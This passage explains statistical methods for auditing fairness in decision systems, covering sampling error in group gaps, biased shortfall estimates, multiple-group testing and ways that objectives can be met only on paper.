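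A gap is also harder to measure than a single rate, because it combines the sampling errors of two groups. With 100 people in each group and observed rates of 60% and 44%, the margin of error is about 14 points for the gap and 10 points for either rate alone. In simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, a test detected a true five-point gap in error rates 9% of the time with 500 people per group and 73% of the time with 8,000. The median subgroup in its patient data had 308 people, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

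Some groups are too small for any result to prove a violation. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the difference is statistically significant. Testing against a low floor also requires a large group. If the floor is 5%, a group that received no offers must have at least 59 members for an auditor to show a shortfall at the usual 5% significance level, whereas six are enough if the floor is 40%.

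Ignoring these limits makes verdicts unstable. When Ferrara and colleagues split criminal-justice data at random 20 times, a fixed ten-point threshold flagged one small group in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result every time. *Same Model, Different People* found that rerunning models under different numerical settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose interval included the five-point threshold, but none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

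### Why estimated shortfalls are too high

Suppose B's true rate is exactly 40%, so it has no shortfall, and auditors repeatedly sample 100 people. About half of the samples give a rate below 40% and show a shortfall. The others count as zero, however far above 40% they are, so they can't cancel out the shortfalls. The average estimated shortfall is about

0.4 × √(f(1 − f) ÷ n)

where f is the floor and the 0.4 comes from the shape of the bell curve. For a 40% floor, this is about 2 points with 100 people and 0.6 points with 1,000.

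An estimated gap is also biased if the auditor ignores which group has the higher rate. The table shows average estimates from samples of 100 people per group.

| True rates (A/B) | B's true shortfall | B's average estimated shortfall | True gap | Average estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/40 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 44/44 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 60/40 | 0 | 2.0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 60/30 | 10 | 10.0 | 30 | 30.0 |

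Each bias is largest when the system has only just met its objective, so a compliant system will often look as if it has narrowly failed. A city with a floor can avoid most of this bias by aiming a few points above the floor. At a true rate of 50%, the average false shortfall is close to zero. A city that aims for equal rates can't add a margin in this way, because moving either rate away from the other creates a real gap. If auditors keep the sign of the gap, errors in the two directions cancel out over many samples, though any one sample is just as noisy.

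A false shortfall may lead the city to give B places unnecessarily, while a false gap may lead it to take places from a group that was never ahead.

The bias grows with the number of groups. With ten groups of 100 people whose true rates are all 40%, the largest estimated shortfall averages about 7.5 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimated rates averages about 15 points. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found that all six measures of variation between groups that they examined were biased upward. For the variance, they correct the bias by subtracting the average sampling variance of the groups' rates.

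Bootstrapping, which estimates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, adds a second round of noise, so a second correction subtracts that too. In 1,000 simulations of 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true rate of 80%, none of the 95% intervals included the true variance of zero with no correction or only the first. With both corrections, 99.7% of the intervals included it. On US census data, true positive rates seemed to differ clearly by race and by age, but after both corrections the intervals included zero.

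*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a disparity that sampling error can't explain. Its "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. The equivalent for a floor is

max(0, floor − upper end of the interval)

A group's shortfall can be scored as the distance from the floor down to the upper end of the group's 95% confidence interval, or zero if the interval reaches the floor. If the observed rate is 30% and the floor is 40%, the score is about 1 point with 100 people and 7 points with 1,000. This method prevents most false alarms but can hide most of a real shortfall in a small group. An auditor should therefore publish the ordinary estimate, the interval and the sample size next to the score, and treat a small group with a score of zero as unresolved rather than compliant.

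Checking a system on its own training data can make the gaps between groups look smaller than they are. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that gaps were larger on new data than on training data, especially when the training set was small. Some methods meant to reduce gaps increased this difference between training and new data, in some cases doubling it.

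### Checking many groups at once

A system can meet its floor for every group defined by one characteristic but miss it for groups defined by a combination of characteristics. Suppose B has 250 people in each of four subgroups, and the city selects 70% of northern women and of southern men, but 10% of northern men and of southern women. Women, men, northerners and southerners in B each have a selection rate of 40%. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is closely related to learning to predict the system's decisions from people's protected characteristics.

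Testing many groups leads to false alarms. If 58 groups are all exactly at the acceptable limit and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, about three will fail by chance. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, set different standards for clearing groups and for flagging them. To clear groups, they calculate bounds that hold for all of them at once with 95% confidence. To flag groups, they only limit the expected share of flags that are false, because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly clearing one. They used the second standard to examine COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They looked for false positive rates more than five percentage points above average and kept the expected share of false flags to 10%.

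If the city wants to promise that every group meets its floor, it needs the stricter standard. A simple way to meet that standard is to divide the permitted 5% error by the number of groups. With ten groups, the interval for an observed 44% in a sample of 1,000 widens to between 39.6% and 48.4%, so the city can no longer conclude that the group meets a 40% floor.

Tang and colleagues flag groups using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group, which is the chance of seeing evidence at least this strong if the group were only just within the limit, and ranks the groups from smallest p-value to largest. With 58 groups and a 10% limit on false flags, the auditor finds the last group whose p-value is no more than its rank ÷ 58 × 10%, then flags it and every group ranked before it. On COMPAS data, the procedure flagged Black men under 25 for a high rate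 of positive predictions.

Such methods can still miss many violations. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated an audit of 26 groups. One method found only 47% of the violating groups in one configuration, and two others raised too many false flags. Tools that search for subgroups automatically can also fail. In tests reported in *FairTree* (2026), a rival tool, SliceLine, detected nothing in any of 24 simulated conditions at its default setting. Before trusting a result that shows no violations, an auditor can add a known shortfall to a copy of the data and check whether the tool finds it.

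The number of groups also determines how much data the auditor needs. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 groups. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that the sample needed to test the worst gap grows in proportion to the number of groups. The paper proposes testing the average gap among the worst-treated groups instead. The sample then grows at most with the square root of the number of groups, by a factor of at most 32 instead of 1,024 in this example, but a severe problem in one small group may not show up in the average.

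Some other measures multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so a 30-point gap for 2% of people counts as 0.6 points. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects to measures that apply a weaker fairness standard to smaller groups in this way. A city can instead keep the same minimum rate for every group and sample more people from the small ones.

### Reporting rates and gaps together

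A smaller gap between groups doesn't show that anyone is better off. In *Yielding Fairness*, Tavory, Bar and colleagues (2026) studied systems that block risky accounts or payments. They call a block contested if another accepted rule would have let the account through. In 240 tests on new data, penalizing the difference between groups narrowed the gap in contested blocks 144 times. In 137 of those cases, contested blocks became more common in at least one group, which a report of the gap alone would not show.

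An average over many tests can mislead in the same way. Tavory and colleagues designed another policy to keep at least 95% of the original system's loss prevention. It kept 94.6% on average, close to the target, but fell short in 136 of 240 tests. A city with several groups or sites should report how many fall below the minimum rate, as well as the average rate.

The rates also help readers interpret the size of a gap because, as Yeh and colleagues pointed out, a small difference in percentage points can be large in relative terms. If the city publishes each group's rate and sample size, readers can calculate the difference, the ratio and the shortfall.

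### Repeating the check after deployment

Rates can change after deployment even if the software doesn't, because different people apply, budgets change or staff begin to override the system. Frequent checks find these changes sooner but produce more false alarms. If 100 people in B apply each month and their true selection rate is 44%, the observed rate will fall below 40% in about one month in five. If the true rate is exactly 40% and the city tests for a shortfall every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

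Combining a year's data gives 1,200 people and a margin of error of about three percentage points, but a sudden drop could then go unnoticed for months. The city could review individual files after a bad month and use the combined data to decide whether it has kept its promise. It should also check again whenever it changes the model, the cut-offs or the number of places.

### Objectives met only on paper

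Even when a precise estimate shows that the city has met its objective, the people the objective was meant to help may have gained little. Each way this can happen is visible in other figures.

| Objective | How it can be met on paper | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Selecting people who don't benefit | Offers rise, but few of the extra people finish |
| Floor | Hiding a subgroup below the floor | Rates differ widely within the group |
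| Floor | Shrinking the denominator | The number of people counted falls, or doesn't match outside records |
| Floor | Never raising an easy floor | No group has a shortfall for years, and the floor has never changed a decision |
| Equal rates | Lowering the top group | The gap narrows, but the lowest rate doesn't rise |
| Equal rates | Choosing carelessly within one group | Selection rates match, but completion rates or true positive rates don't |

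To raise B's selection rate from 30% to 40%, the city could admit 100 more people from the band with a 40% chance of finishing, and about 40 of them would finish. If it admitted them from the 20% band instead, the selection rate would be the same but only about 20 would finish. Careless selection can lose more finishers under equal rates. With both groups at 45%, B has about 290 finishers if the city selects by score, but only 180 if it fills the 450 places at random.

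The city could also reach 40% in B without making more offers. If it marks 250 of the group's 1,000 applications as incomplete and leaves them out, its 300 offers are 40% of the remaining 750. Excluding applications can make the groups' rates equal in the same way. The city might have a good reason to exclude some applicants, for example because they don't want a place, but it should publish how many it excluded from each group and why.

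A hidden subgroup is harder to detect because the auditor has to know how to divide the group. Dividing it by district, age or sex will reveal the subgroup only if the shortfall varies with one of those characteristics. Complaints and appeals can suggest other divisions to test.

A floor that is too easy to meet is the hardest of these failures to recognise from the rates, because a system with an adequate floor can also go a long time without a shortfall. To tell the two apart, an auditor can look up why the city chose that floor, such as how many people in B can't find steady work without training, and check whether the floor still covers them.
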